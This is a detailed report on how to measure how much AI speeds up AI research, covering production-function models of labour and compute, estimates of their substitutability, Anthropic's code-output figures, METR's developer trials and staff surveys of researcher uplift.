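The share of tasks that AI leads depends on how finely someone divides the work. Suppose a list has ten tasks and AI leads two of them, or 20%. If someone splits one of those two into five, AI leads 6 tasks out of 14, or 43%, although the work itself hasn't changed.

Weighting tasks by importance helps, but the result depends heavily on the weights. Udinmwen reports that in OpenAI's tests, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, and 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. The plain average is 50%. If these kinds of work took up 10%, 30% and 60% of researchers' time, the weighted average would be 37%.

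Automation changes how people spend their working time, so weighting tasks by time gives different results depending on which week supplies the weights. The researcher in the earlier example used to divide a 40-hour week equally between coding and other work. Suppose AI now leads all the coding and makes it ten times faster. Weighted by the old week, AI leads half the work. If the researcher produces the same output as before, coding takes 2 hours out of 22, so weighted by the new week, AI leads only 9%. If the researcher instead keeps coding for 20 hours and completes ten times as many coding tasks, AI leads 91% of all completed tasks, assuming that each task used to take an hour. The old week is the right basis for estimating uplift, but it gives no weight to work that did not exist before, such as reading the logs of thirty agents.

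An old list of research tasks may also lose its meaning. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarise results, which AI systems doing research may not need if they can share information in other ways. Future systems might even make progress by methods that look nothing like current research, in which case a list of human tasks would miss most of what mattered.

The share of research tasks that AI does, even with perfect time weights, does not predict how much research will speed up. Chan and colleagues warn that AI could do almost all of the research while progress is still limited by one thing that only people can do, such as setting the overall direction. A developer's automation index might then rise from 50% to 95% with little change in its pace, but automating the last 5% could speed up progress dramatically. In its first report on research acceleration, from September,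 OpenAI says that its researchers' use of agents is growing rapidly and that they write code faster and run more experiments. It expects overall progress to grow more slowly than any of these because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

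## From faster researchers to faster progress

A researcher uplift of 3 speeds up research by less than three times when experiment compute stays the same. How much less depends on how well extra labour can make up for scarce compute. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, an equation that gives the output an organisation can get from each combination of inputs. The idea production function treated research effort as a single quantity, *S*. To work out how much a researcher uplift speeds up research, we have to split *S* into research labour and experiment compute.

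### Two ways to combine labour and compute

The most common production function is named after Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas, who applied it to American manufacturing in 1928. For research, it says

research effort = *L*^*a* · *K*^(1−*a*).

*L* is research labour and *K* is experiment compute, each measured as a multiple of its present level. The exponent *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters. If *a* is 0.55, 10% more labour raises effort by about 5.4%, and 10% more of both inputs raises it by 10%. At this value of *a*, each doubling of labour multiplies effort by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, however little compute is available.

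That last property is hard to believe at the extremes, since a million researchers sharing one chip would get little done. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES, has an extra parameter that can limit how far labour alone can go:

research effort = [*a* · *L*^ρ + (1 − *a*) · *K*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, not the logistic function from the capability index. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ%.

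- At σ = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes in the comparison that Kwa (2026) uses. More labour without more compute achieves nothing.
- Between 0 and 1, more labour helps, but effort approaches a ceiling that only more compute can raise. Economists call such inputs complements.
- At σ = 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, and there is no ceiling.
- Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, like butter and margarine. At very high values, effort is just a weighted sum of the two, and a company could do research with either one alone.

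### How much uplift doubles the pace

Ryan Greenblatt proposes a Cobb-Douglas form for AI companies in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

With compute fixed, the pace of research rises in proportion to uplift^0.55, so doubling the pace requires an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. An uplift of 2 makes research about 1.5 times as fast, and an uplift of 10 makes it about 3.5 times as fast.

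The exponents are Greenblatt's judgment, not a statistical estimate, and small changes in them matter a lot. Greenblatt also considers labour exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible. Doubling the pace takes an uplift of 2.7 if the exponent is 0.7 and an uplift of 10 if it is 0.3.

The elasticity has a less even effect. This table keeps labour's weight at 0.55 and varies only σ.

| Elasticity of substitution | Uplift that doubles the pace | Fastest possible pace with fixed compute |
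|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | 1 |
| 0.3 | impossible | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 3.9 | 24 |
| 1 | 3.5 | no limit |
| 2 | 3.1 | no limit |
| Very high | 2.8 | no limit |

If the elasticity is above 0.8, it matters less than the exponent. If it is below about 0.46, the pace cannot double even if AI makes researchers infinitely fast. But a company could not tell from a modest uplift which row it was in. With an uplift of 2, the pace would be 1.4 times the old one at an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.5 times at an elasticity of 2, and no existing measure of progress is precise enough to detect that difference. Greenblatt leans towards Cobb-Douglas, but only for increases of less than about thirtyfold.

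AI agents also use chips that could have run experiments, so experiment compute can fall even when total compute is fixed. If agents use a fifth of the experiment compute, the pace of progress falls by about 10% before counting the agents' work, and the uplift needed to double the original pace rises from 3.5 to 4.2.

Anthropic's threshold concerns capabilities, which depend on training compute as well as research. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. If training compute keeps growing as before, algorithmic progress has to be 2.5 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, which takes an uplift of 5.3. In Anthropic's illustration, compute and algorithms contribute equally, so algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast, which takes an uplift of 7.4. Kwa uses an uplift of 3.5 as the point where Anthropic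 would reach its threshold, which is too low if progress from training compute continues at its usual rate.

Other models require a larger uplift. Greenblatt reads the one by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as requiring an uplift of about 8. Anthropic wrote that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed from its AI model Mythos Preview. Its staff had reported an uplift of about 4, so the required uplift would be about 40. Greenblatt finds this very hard to believe. In the two-thirds model, the figure would be right if labour's exponent were 0.25, or if compute imposed a ceiling not far above the required pace. Anthropic has not published the model behind its figure, so outsiders can't check which of these it assumed, or whether its survey measured uplift in this sense.

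In practice, companies keep buying chips, and with an exponent of 0.45, tripling compute each year multiplies research effort by 1.6 each year. Kwa calculates that if compute grew eightfold over two years while uplift reached 3.5, research would go 5.1 times as fast, but AI's help would account for only a doubling. The 5.1 figure is an upper limit on the change in pace, because ideas would also get harder to find, which would take up some of the extra effort.

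### Faster researchers and more researchers

An uplift of 4 could be serial or parallel. Serial uplift is the factor by which everyone at the company would have to speed up all their work, including meetings, for the company to do equally well without AI. Parallel uplift is the factor by which the company would have to multiply its staff instead, with the same mix of skills and the same knowledge of the company. The 3.5 in the calculation above is a serial uplift.

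Making researchers faster speeds up progress more than adding researchers does. Suppose a project consists of eight experiments, and each depends on the result of the one before. A researcher who works twice as fast can halve the time spent between experiments. A second researcher mostly has to wait for the same results, or else starts on another project and may test an idea that a colleague is already testing. This duplication is the usual reason for a λ below 1. Greenblatt's exponents can still sum to 1, because they apply to speed. If people and chips all ran twice as fast, a year's research would take six months with no duplication, but it would take longer than that with twice as many people and chips.

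If doubling the number of researchers helps only as much as making them 1.4 times as fast (an exponent of 0.5, chosen for illustration), then doubling the pace of progress with fixed compute takes about 12 times as many researchers. It would take 3.5 times as many if doubling their number helped as much as doubling their speed.

AI agents supply both kinds. An agent that takes ten minutes to write a script that used to take a day shortens the chain of experiments, while thirty agents working on thirty different ideas are more like new staff. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. If an agent's hour were worth a person's, OpenAI would have 4.1 times as much labour. Greenblatt's formula would then make research 2.2 times as fast if the increase is entered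 as speed, but only 1.5 times as fast if it is entered as headcount, with the exponent of 0.5. In practice, an agent's hour is worth many human hours on some tasks and nothing on others.

Neither definition quite fits what AI does. A commenter on the Redwood Research post notes that if AI-free staff worked faster at everything, they still wouldn't write as much code as ordinary staff with AI, because coding would still be slow for them relative to other work. They would spend the extra time on something else. Anyone answering a survey question about serial uplift therefore has to compare their own company with one that does a different mix of research.

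### What past research reveals about the exponents

Because so much depends on a few exponents, estimating them would be better than guessing. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho compare four methods in *Estimating Idea Production*. The simplest divides the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of research effort, which gives only the ratio of λ to β. Regression can separate the two if effort has varied enough. Maximum likelihood does the same with an explicit model of the randomness in progress, including sudden jumps. Bayesian methods start from a range of plausible values and narrow it using the available data.

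The survey first uses Bloom and colleagues' figures for the US economy, which cover 67 years. Productivity and research effort rose together over that period, with a correlation of 0.974. This makes their effects hard to separate. The effective number of observations is multiplied by 1 − 0.974², so the 67 years contain about as much information as three. The best estimate of λ is 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. The survey could not statistically rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort as Bloom and colleagues measure it had no effect on productivity. Few economists believe that, but their reasons have to rest on other evidence.

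Computer chess provides better data. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes in huge numbers of games, so both the number of tests and the program's strength are on record. The estimate of λ from these data is 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08, so doubling the number of tests would make progress about 31% faster. Because the input is tests, this is arguably closer to an exponent on experiment compute than on all research effort, and it isn't far from Greenblatt's 0.45. However, the data don't include the developers' time, and people may run more tests when the program is already improving quickly, which would make tests look more effective than they are.

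Dividing growth rates would have been misleading in this case, because it gives a ratio of λ to β of 2.4, while the full model gives 0.8.

For each of four other kinds of software, the survey had little more than one average rate of progress. The estimate of λ for computer vision is 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.3 to 6. For programs that solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems, the range is 0.4 to 11. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects estimates from older studies of countries and firms, which put the exponent on research effort anywhere from 0.10 to 0.85, so doubling effort might speed up progress by 7% or by 80%.

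### Can labour replace compute?

None of these studies separates labour from compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to do so with 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assume that each company bought the cheapest mix of people and compute for its research, so that its response to changing prices reveals σ:

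log(compute / staff) = constant + σ · log(wage / price of compute).

If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to a researcher's pay, a company keeps the same amount of compute per researcher when σ is 0 and uses ten times as much when σ is 1. Compute became far cheaper over the decade, and the companies' use of it grew even faster than its price fell. The estimate of σ is 2.58, which means a tenfold fall in the relative price would lead a company to use 380 times as much compute per researcher. By this measure, labour and compute are strong substitutes.

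Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. They supposed that researchers need experiments at close to the scale of the best models more than they need raw compute, and those models keep growing. If compute becomes ten times as cheap while the largest training run becomes a thousand times as big, an experiment at that scale costs a hundred times as much. Under this assumption, the price of experiments was rising faster than researchers' pay, but companies kept buying them, presumably because researchers could not replace them. The estimate of σ becomes −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

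So the same purchases imply either that compute hardly limits faster researchers or that it limits them completely. Which is right depends on whether small experiments remain informative as models grow, and Whitfill and Wu don't settle that. They have better data for the first version, but adding the size of training runs to the equation changed the result, which should not have happened if that version were correct.

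The data are too weak to settle the question. The companies do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu set it to a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, though that number is half of what the regression is supposed to explain. The assumption also puts the same series on both sides of the equation, so the very close fit (an R² of 0.98) provides little reassurance. The staff counts include people who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

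One of their checks doesn't quite agree with the others, although they report that all of them do. With a different calculation of compute prices, the first estimate drops from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1. With only the years from 2020, it is 1.49.

More careful statistics would not help much, because all four companies faced the same cheapening chips, rising salaries and growing models. Their 27 observations therefore amount to far fewer than 27 independent tests, much as 67 years of US data amounted to three. Anything else that grew over the decade, such as investors' willingness to pay for data centres, could produce the same pattern. It would help if a company created variation on purpose. It could give randomly chosen teams twice the usual compute for a few months and measure how much more they discover. Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomised trials. The breakdown of compute that Anthropic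 wants companies to publish would at least replace the assumed one-third with real figures.

The answer matters most for the fear that AI could improve itself at an ever-increasing rate on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and Wu work out the conditions for this, assuming that AI can do everything a researcher does and that better algorithms let more copies run. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as research advances. If σ equals 1, λ times labour's exponent must exceed β. If σ is above 1, λ itself must exceed β. The values for chips from Bloom and colleagues, λ = 1 and β = 0.2, satisfy the last two conditions. The values for Stockfish, λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, satisfy neither, although they are uncertain enough that the last condition might still hold.

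### The slowest task and the ways around it

In 2017, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones gave a general reason to expect a low elasticity. When production needs many different tasks, growth depends less on the tasks machines do well than on those that are essential and hard to improve. As the automated tasks become nearly free, almost all time and money goes into the rest. For AI research, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several possible bottlenecks, including human labour, experiment compute, the compute that runs agents, training compute and data.

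*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separately models two ways AI can improve. AI can do more work per unit of compute, and it can take over tasks that only people could do before. If tasks are complements, running more copies of the same AI soon stops helping, because the tasks it can't do hold back progress. Removing that bottleneck requires AI that can do those tasks.

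The usual reply is that people change how they divide their time once one part of the job becomes much faster. Kwa gives a formula for researchers who divide their hours as well as they can. It gives these results for the earlier example, in which a researcher spends half the week coding and coding becomes ten times as fast.

| Elasticity between coding and other work | Share of the week spent coding afterwards | Uplift |
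|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 24% | 2.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 3.2 |
| 2 | 91% | 5.5 |

The first row is the strict bottleneck from the start of the report. Even there, the researcher gains by moving hours from coding to whatever is holding up the work. In the lower rows, the researcher switches to projects that need more code. Kwa argues that a lower row must describe Anthropic's staff, because their code output rose eightfold and could only have doubled under a strict bottleneck. That inference fails if most of the new code isn't very useful.

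When AI saves researchers time, a company can easily reassign those hours to other work, but it can't convert them into compute. It can order more chips, as Tadepalli expects a company with faster researchers to do, but they take time to arrive. Until then, the best option is to choose experiments more carefully.

Suppose a team has enough compute to test ten ideas a month, and AI increases the number it can choose from from 20 to 60. If the team could rank its ideas perfectly and the ideas' values followed a bell curve, the average tested idea would go from about 0.8 to 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Tripling the number of ideas again, to 180, would raise that average to only 2.0. So labour can substitute for compute, but with diminishing returns, and only to the extent that researchers can recognise a good idea before testing it.

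Scientists outside AI companies already report a similar backlog of ideas. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. More respondents said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown than said it had shrunk. Respondents also spent substantial time checking AI's output. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck has moved to physical experiments and validation.

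We would expect a growing backlog if ideas and tests are complements, but progress can still speed up while the backlog grows. If scientists test the best ideas first, the ones left waiting may be those they wouldn't have bothered to write down without AI. The survey also counts all hypotheses equally and relies on scientists' own impressions of how their work has changed.

Those impressions may overstate what faster tasks achieve. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. For the average scientist, reading and writing made up more than half of scientific messages. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because it would speed up research tasks. But people start by giving AI the tasks it does well, which may not be the tasks that hold up the research.

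This limit is weaker where AI can also do the checking. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that fields will speed up at different rates for this reason, with mathematics ahead because software such as Lean can verify a proof with little effort. AI research is somewhere between mathematics and laboratory science. Its experiments run on computers, and an agent can start one without asking anybody, but a large one may occupy thousands of chips for weeks. A developer that wants to know whether a shortage of compute is slowing its researchers could record how long experiments wait for chips once the code is ready, and how good the untested ideas are.

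## Measuring the productivity of individual researchers

So far, researcher uplift has been an assumed number. To use it in a production function, a company has to measure how much more its researchers achieve with AI. It can count what they produce, time them at work, or ask them how much AI helps. All three methods have produced misleading results, and AI has made each of them less reliable.

### Why a researcher's output is hard to count

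A clothing factory can measure each worker's productivity by counting shirts, because the factory chooses the design and every shirt is worth the same. Researchers mostly choose their own tasks. Two people may each finish five experiments in a month, but one may have picked important questions and the other easy ones. When AI makes some kinds of work easier, researchers do more of that work, so the mix of tasks changes along with the speed.

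The quality of the work often becomes clear only months later. A training method may look good until someone tries it on a large model, and faulty code counts as output as soon as an engineer adds it to the codebase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that an automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website, which the company's engineers had missed at the time.

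Much of a researcher's value also comes from helping colleagues do better work. Someone who builds a good tool for running experiments, or talks a colleague out of a bad experiment, may contribute more than the person with the most results. The effect on colleagues can also be negative. Anthropic found that as its engineers produced more code, human review became a bottleneck, so one person's extra output now takes up other people's time. Comparing staff who use AI with staff who don't would miss this effect, because the extra review burden falls on both groups.

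### From lines of code to several measures at once

Software companies have tried to measure individual productivity for half a century, and many began by counting lines of code. The count depends on the programming language. Suppose one team writes a program in a low-level language, which takes 10,000 lines, and another writes the same program in a more expressive language, which takes 2,500. Writing the code takes the first team 10 months and the second 2.5, and design and testing take each team another 5 months. The first team produces 667 lines a month and the second 333, although the second finishes in half the time.

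Counting lines also penalises people who simplify code. In 1982, managers at Apple asked programmers to report each week how many lines they had written. A colleague later recalled that Bill Atkinson had just rewritten part of the graphics software, making it about six times as fast and 2,000 lines shorter. He reported −2,000 lines.

Allan Albrecht of IBM proposed function points in 1979 to measure what a program does for its users instead of how long it is. In his original scheme, an analyst counts the program's features and weights them:

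function points = 4 × inputs + 5 × outputs + 4 × inquiries + 10 × master files.

A program with 10 kinds of input, 8 kinds of output, 5 kinds of inquiry and 4 master files scores 140 function points, whatever language it is written in. The analyst can then adjust the total by up to a quarter for difficulty. This method works fairly well for business software such as payroll systems, but badly for AI research, where much of the value lies in doing the same thing more efficiently. A training script rewritten to run twice as fast has the same inputs and outputs, so the improvement adds no function points.

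Later frameworks use several measures instead of a single number. The DORA research programme tracks how often a team releases software, how long a change takes to reach users, how often releases fail, and how fast the team recovers. Nicole Forsgren and colleagues proposed the SPACE framework in 2021. It covers satisfaction, performance, activity, communication and efficiency, and they recommend using measures from at least three of these areas. If a team merges more code but its releases fail more often, a manager can see both changes. But neither framework defines how many extra merges make up for one failed release, so a company cannot use either to determine whether its uplift is 1.5 or 3.

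Counting finished pieces of work has the same weakness as counting lines of code. Anthropic gives the example of a developer who uses Claude to write ten pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) in a day. Nine are small documentation updates, and one is a critical infrastructure change.

### What eight times as much code implies

The best-known figure on the productivity of AI researchers is still a count of lines of code. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Elsewhere, the same article gives the baseline as 2021–2025. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, so any baseline within those years gives the same result, but a baseline that includes 2025 covers a year when Claude was already writing some of the code.

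In July, Kwa tried to work out what an eightfold increase over 2021–2024 implies for researcher uplift. Kwa supposes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest version, the value of their research is the square root of code times other work, which gives the two equal weight. If code output rises eightfold and other work stays the same,

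uplift = √(8 × 1) ≈ 2.8.

More generally, the uplift is *M*^*b*, where *M* is the increase in code output and *b* is the share of time that coding used to take. Using one half for *b* is a guess, roughly the median of the values people told Kwa they found reasonable, and the uplift depends heavily on it. If coding took 30% of the time, the uplift would be 1.9. If it took 70%, the uplift would be 4.3.

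By contrast, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work hardly matters. This is surprising, because in the earlier example of researchers who code ten times as fast, changing the elasticity from 0 to 2 tripled the uplift. The difference is that Kwa starts from how much code researchers produce, which depends on both their speed and their hours:

increase in code output = coding speedup × (coding hours now / coding hours before).

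If extra code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend fewer hours coding and more on the tasks that limit their progress. To produce eight times as much code in fewer hours, they must be coding extremely fast, which frees a lot of time for other work. If extra code is a good substitute, they spend most of the week coding, so a much smaller speedup is enough to explain the same output. The overall productivity gain is similar in both cases because the greater value of extra code nearly offsets the smaller speedup.

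| Elasticity | Coding speedup needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.1 |

They cancel so neatly only because of the number 8. Kwa shows that, near an elasticity of 1, raising the elasticity by one unit changes the logarithm of the uplift by about

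*b*(1 − *b*) × [(ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*].

The bracket is zero when ln *M* is 2, or *M* is about 7.4. When *M* is 8, the bracket is only 0.08, so the elasticity changes the uplift by only about 2%. If code output had risen 20-fold, the same model would give an uplift of 3.4 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 6.0 at an elasticity of 2. Kwa estimates from the trend that Anthropic's code output had passed ten times the baseline by the end of June. If the trend continues, uplift estimates made this way will soon depend on the elasticity.

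The table also helps narrow down the elasticity. An elasticity of 0.3 would mean that Anthropic's researchers spend less than an hour and a half of a 40-hour week on code. Kwa finds that implausibly little and therefore puts the elasticity at 0.5 or more. If Anthropic published how its researchers divide their time, outsiders could tell which row of the table applies.

All of this assumes that every line of code is equally valuable and equally easy to speed up. In a more realistic version, Kwa separates low-stakes code, such as a quick plotting script, from high-stakes code, such as the code for a large training run, and assumes that AI speeds up high-stakes code much less. If each kind took half the coding time before, an eightfold rise in lines would mean a 23-fold speedup for low-stakes code and only a 2.8-fold speedup for high-stakes code. The total value of the code would then be about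 six times as high as before, and the uplift would be 2.5. Other plausible splits give an uplift between 2.3 and 2.7.

### Longer code, less useful code and poor use of time

Kwa's estimate is too high if AI uses more lines of code to do the same job. The best evidence comes from ten developers in METR's 2025 trial, who wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa divides the eightfold increase by the middle of that range, 1.83, which reduces it to 4.4-fold. The model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1.

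Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more than a factor of two, because of when the increase happened. Code output per person was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after. AI already wrote most of the code in the first of these quarters, and newer models don't seem to write much longer code than the ones they replaced. Even if the whole rise to 2.5 came from longer code, the remaining increase would be 3.2-fold, and the simple formula would give an uplift of 1.8. But Kwa concedes that researchers who no longer have time to read the code may let it grow longer.

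AI also leads people to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of the dependencies between all the tasks in a project, and a complete redo of a project's statistics for a single check. Such code still has some value. If someone gives up an hour of normal work to produce code that would have taken 25 hours by hand, the code is worth at least that hour, so each hour of handwork it replaced is worth at least a twenty-fifth of a normal one. That minimum is very low, though, and most of the eightfold increase could in principle be code of this kind.

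The minimum, like the rest of Kwa's model, depends on people using their time well. Researchers may write code because it has become fun, because managers encourage it, or because they wrongly believe it helps. Someone who is sure that extra code is a poor substitute for other work could therefore conclude from the eightfold increase that researchers are instead writing too much code.

Another problem is that the average depends on who counts as a contributor. Anthropic divides by the number of people who have added code in the past twelve months, so the average would rise if occasional contributors stopped coding and fall if salespeople started. Kwa thinks such changes are unlikely to matter much. But Anthropic also writes code for the products it sells, and a surge in product code would be little evidence of faster research.

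Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, agrees that a twofold uplift is plausible but thinks Kwa draws too strong a conclusion from one metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic has only about 2.5 times as much useful code, and Rush thinks the argument then fails. Kwa's simple formula would then give an uplift of 1.6. Rush is also more worried than Kwa about who is included in the average.

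Kwa's own central estimate, which covers only the help that coding agents give, is about 2.5. The gap between 1.6 and 2.5 comes almost entirely from guesses about code that Anthropic could examine. Anthropic could sample code written by people and by AI, have a model delete every line the programs don't need, and compare how much is left. Researchers could then judge which of the remaining code their projects had used.

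### Cadillac tasks

Tom Cunningham of METR calls tasks that people do only because AI has made them cheap "Cadillac tasks". They distort any estimate based on how much time AI saves. In a note on how people switch between tasks, METR (2026) distinguishes three quantities:

- Uplift on old tasks is how many times longer the work people did before AI would take without AI than with it.
- Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the work they do now.
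- Uplift in value is how many times more value they produce now. This is what researcher uplift is meant to measure.

Suppose an engineer works eight hours a day and used to write four documents and four pull requests a day, at an hour each. AI halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer now writes four documents and eight pull requests. The old day's work took 8 hours and would now take 6, an uplift of 1.33. The new day's work takes 8 hours and would have taken 12 without AI, an uplift of 1.5. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, it has risen from 4 to 5.7, an uplift of 1.41.

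The gap between the three figures grows with the speedup. In METR's other example, AI cuts the time per pull request from five hours to one.

| | Pull requests 2 times as fast | Pull requests 5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Uplift in value | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Uplift on new tasks | 1.5 | 3 |

Economists face the same problem when they measure the cost of living. When beef becomes cheap relative to fish, people buy more beef. A price index that keeps the old shopping basket ignores the benefit of switching, so it understates how much better off they are. An index based on the new basket overstates the benefit, because it assumes they would have bought all that beef at the old price. For the engineer, the hours each task takes play the role of prices. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove in *Formal Uplift* that uplift in value lies between the other two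 if people divide their time as well as possible and doubling every kind of work doubles the total value. The underlying result on price indexes goes back to Alexander Konüs in 1924.

Statisticians often take the geometric mean of the estimates from the two baskets, known as the Fisher index. This gives exactly the right answer in both of METR's examples. It is less useful for Cadillac tasks, where the two estimates can be very different.

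METR (2026) gives an example in a report on a survey of technical workers. Suppose a researcher spends 36 hours of the week on ordinary work that AI does not speed up, and the other 4 building a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. This week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 3.9. The uplift on old tasks is 1. The researcher's choices show only that the website was worth somewhere between 4 and 120 hours of ordinary work, so the uplift in value could be anything from 1 to 3.9. The Fisher index gives 2.0, but nothing about the website makes that more likely than 1.1.

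Anthropic describes a real case that may be similar. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. If supervising Claude took the engineer a month, that was a 48-fold speedup. But Anthropic had not chosen to spend four years of an engineer's time on these errors, so fixing them was presumably worth less than that, though it may still have been worth much more than a month.

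Studies of what people do with AI tend to measure new tasks. METR (2026) estimated from records of coding sessions that seven of its technical staff finished their AI-assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast in January 2026 as they would have without AI. The researcher who made the estimate calls it a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain was much smaller. The estimated speedups may also have been higher for staff who ran more agents at once.

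Even a list of old tasks can mislead if its categories are too broad. Tamkin and McCrory estimated in 2025 that Claude raises productivity by roughly 17% across the economy. They found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of tasks in the O\*NET database, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for the tasks people gave it by 80%. METR objects that people may give Claude only the parts of each category that it does well. Someone whose job includes writing reports might use Claude for quick memos but still spend most of their time on reports where it is little help.

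### METR's developer trials

A randomised trial avoids some of these problems because chance decides which tasks people may use AI for. In METR's trial in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took about 20% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but afterwards the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. Kwa attributes part of this error to the developers' inexperience with AI, which would not apply to Anthropic's staff.

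Becker and colleagues began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. METR (2026) reported the following February that the 10 developers who returned from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both confidence intervals include zero.

METR thinks the real speedup was probably larger, because the trial missed the people and tasks that AI helps most. The developers who refused to work without AI were those who expected the most from it. Paying $50 an hour instead of $150 probably made recruitment harder too. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI.

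Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand, and AI cuts eight of them to 9 hours each and the other two to 1 hour each. The total falls from 100 hours to 74, a speedup of 1.35. If the developer keeps the two tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, the measured total falls from 80 hours to 72, a speedup of only 1.11. The bias also grows as AI improves, because developers then have more to lose by submitting a task.

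The time spent on each task is also hard to measure when a developer runs several agents at once. Suppose a developer starts three agents on three tasks, each of which would take three hours by hand, and all of them finish after three hours. AI seems to have saved no time if the developer records three hours for each task, but seems to have made the work three times as fast if the developer records one hour for each. Some participants told METR that they often worked on something else while waiting for an agent and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

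METR concluded that its data were only very weak evidence of how much the speedup had grown. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) expresses more confidence that newer models cause "material acceleration". This judgment is reasonable given the direction of the bias, but it is based more on what developers told METR, and on which tasks they refused to do without AI, than on the measured times.

METR ran a pilot in November with fixed tasks, so participants could not choose convenient ones. They also could not switch to other work, and the freedom to do so is part of the benefit of AI. METR is considering shorter, better-paid trials, and trials in which each participant uses AI for every task or for none. The all-or-none design would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but could make even more of them refuse to take part.

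### Asking the staff

Surveys are cheap, and a company can run one in a day. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, most of them outside the large AI companies. It asked about speed and value separately because it suspected that people asked about productivity usually think of speed. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in value was by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question.

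Respondents' answers did not vary with the wording of the questions as they should have. One question asked how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI. Another asked what fraction of the value respondents would have produced without AI, which should be one divided by the first answer but often wasn't. A third asked how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to match their work with AI. METR expected higher answers to this question, since ten people rarely achieve ten times as much as one, but found no clear difference. The answers therefore seem too rough to distinguish the effect of making researchers faster from that of adding more researchers.

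METR also examined seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the lowest gains of any group. They may have been more accurate because they knew about the 2025 trial, or they may have overcorrected. The sample is unlikely to be typical, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

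In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median reported uplift from Mythos Preview was about 4. Anthropic asked them to consider the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude Cadillac tasks. METR suspects, however, that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they do now. Anthropic expects that the true uplift was somewhat lower and that many respondents had not thought carefully about the question.

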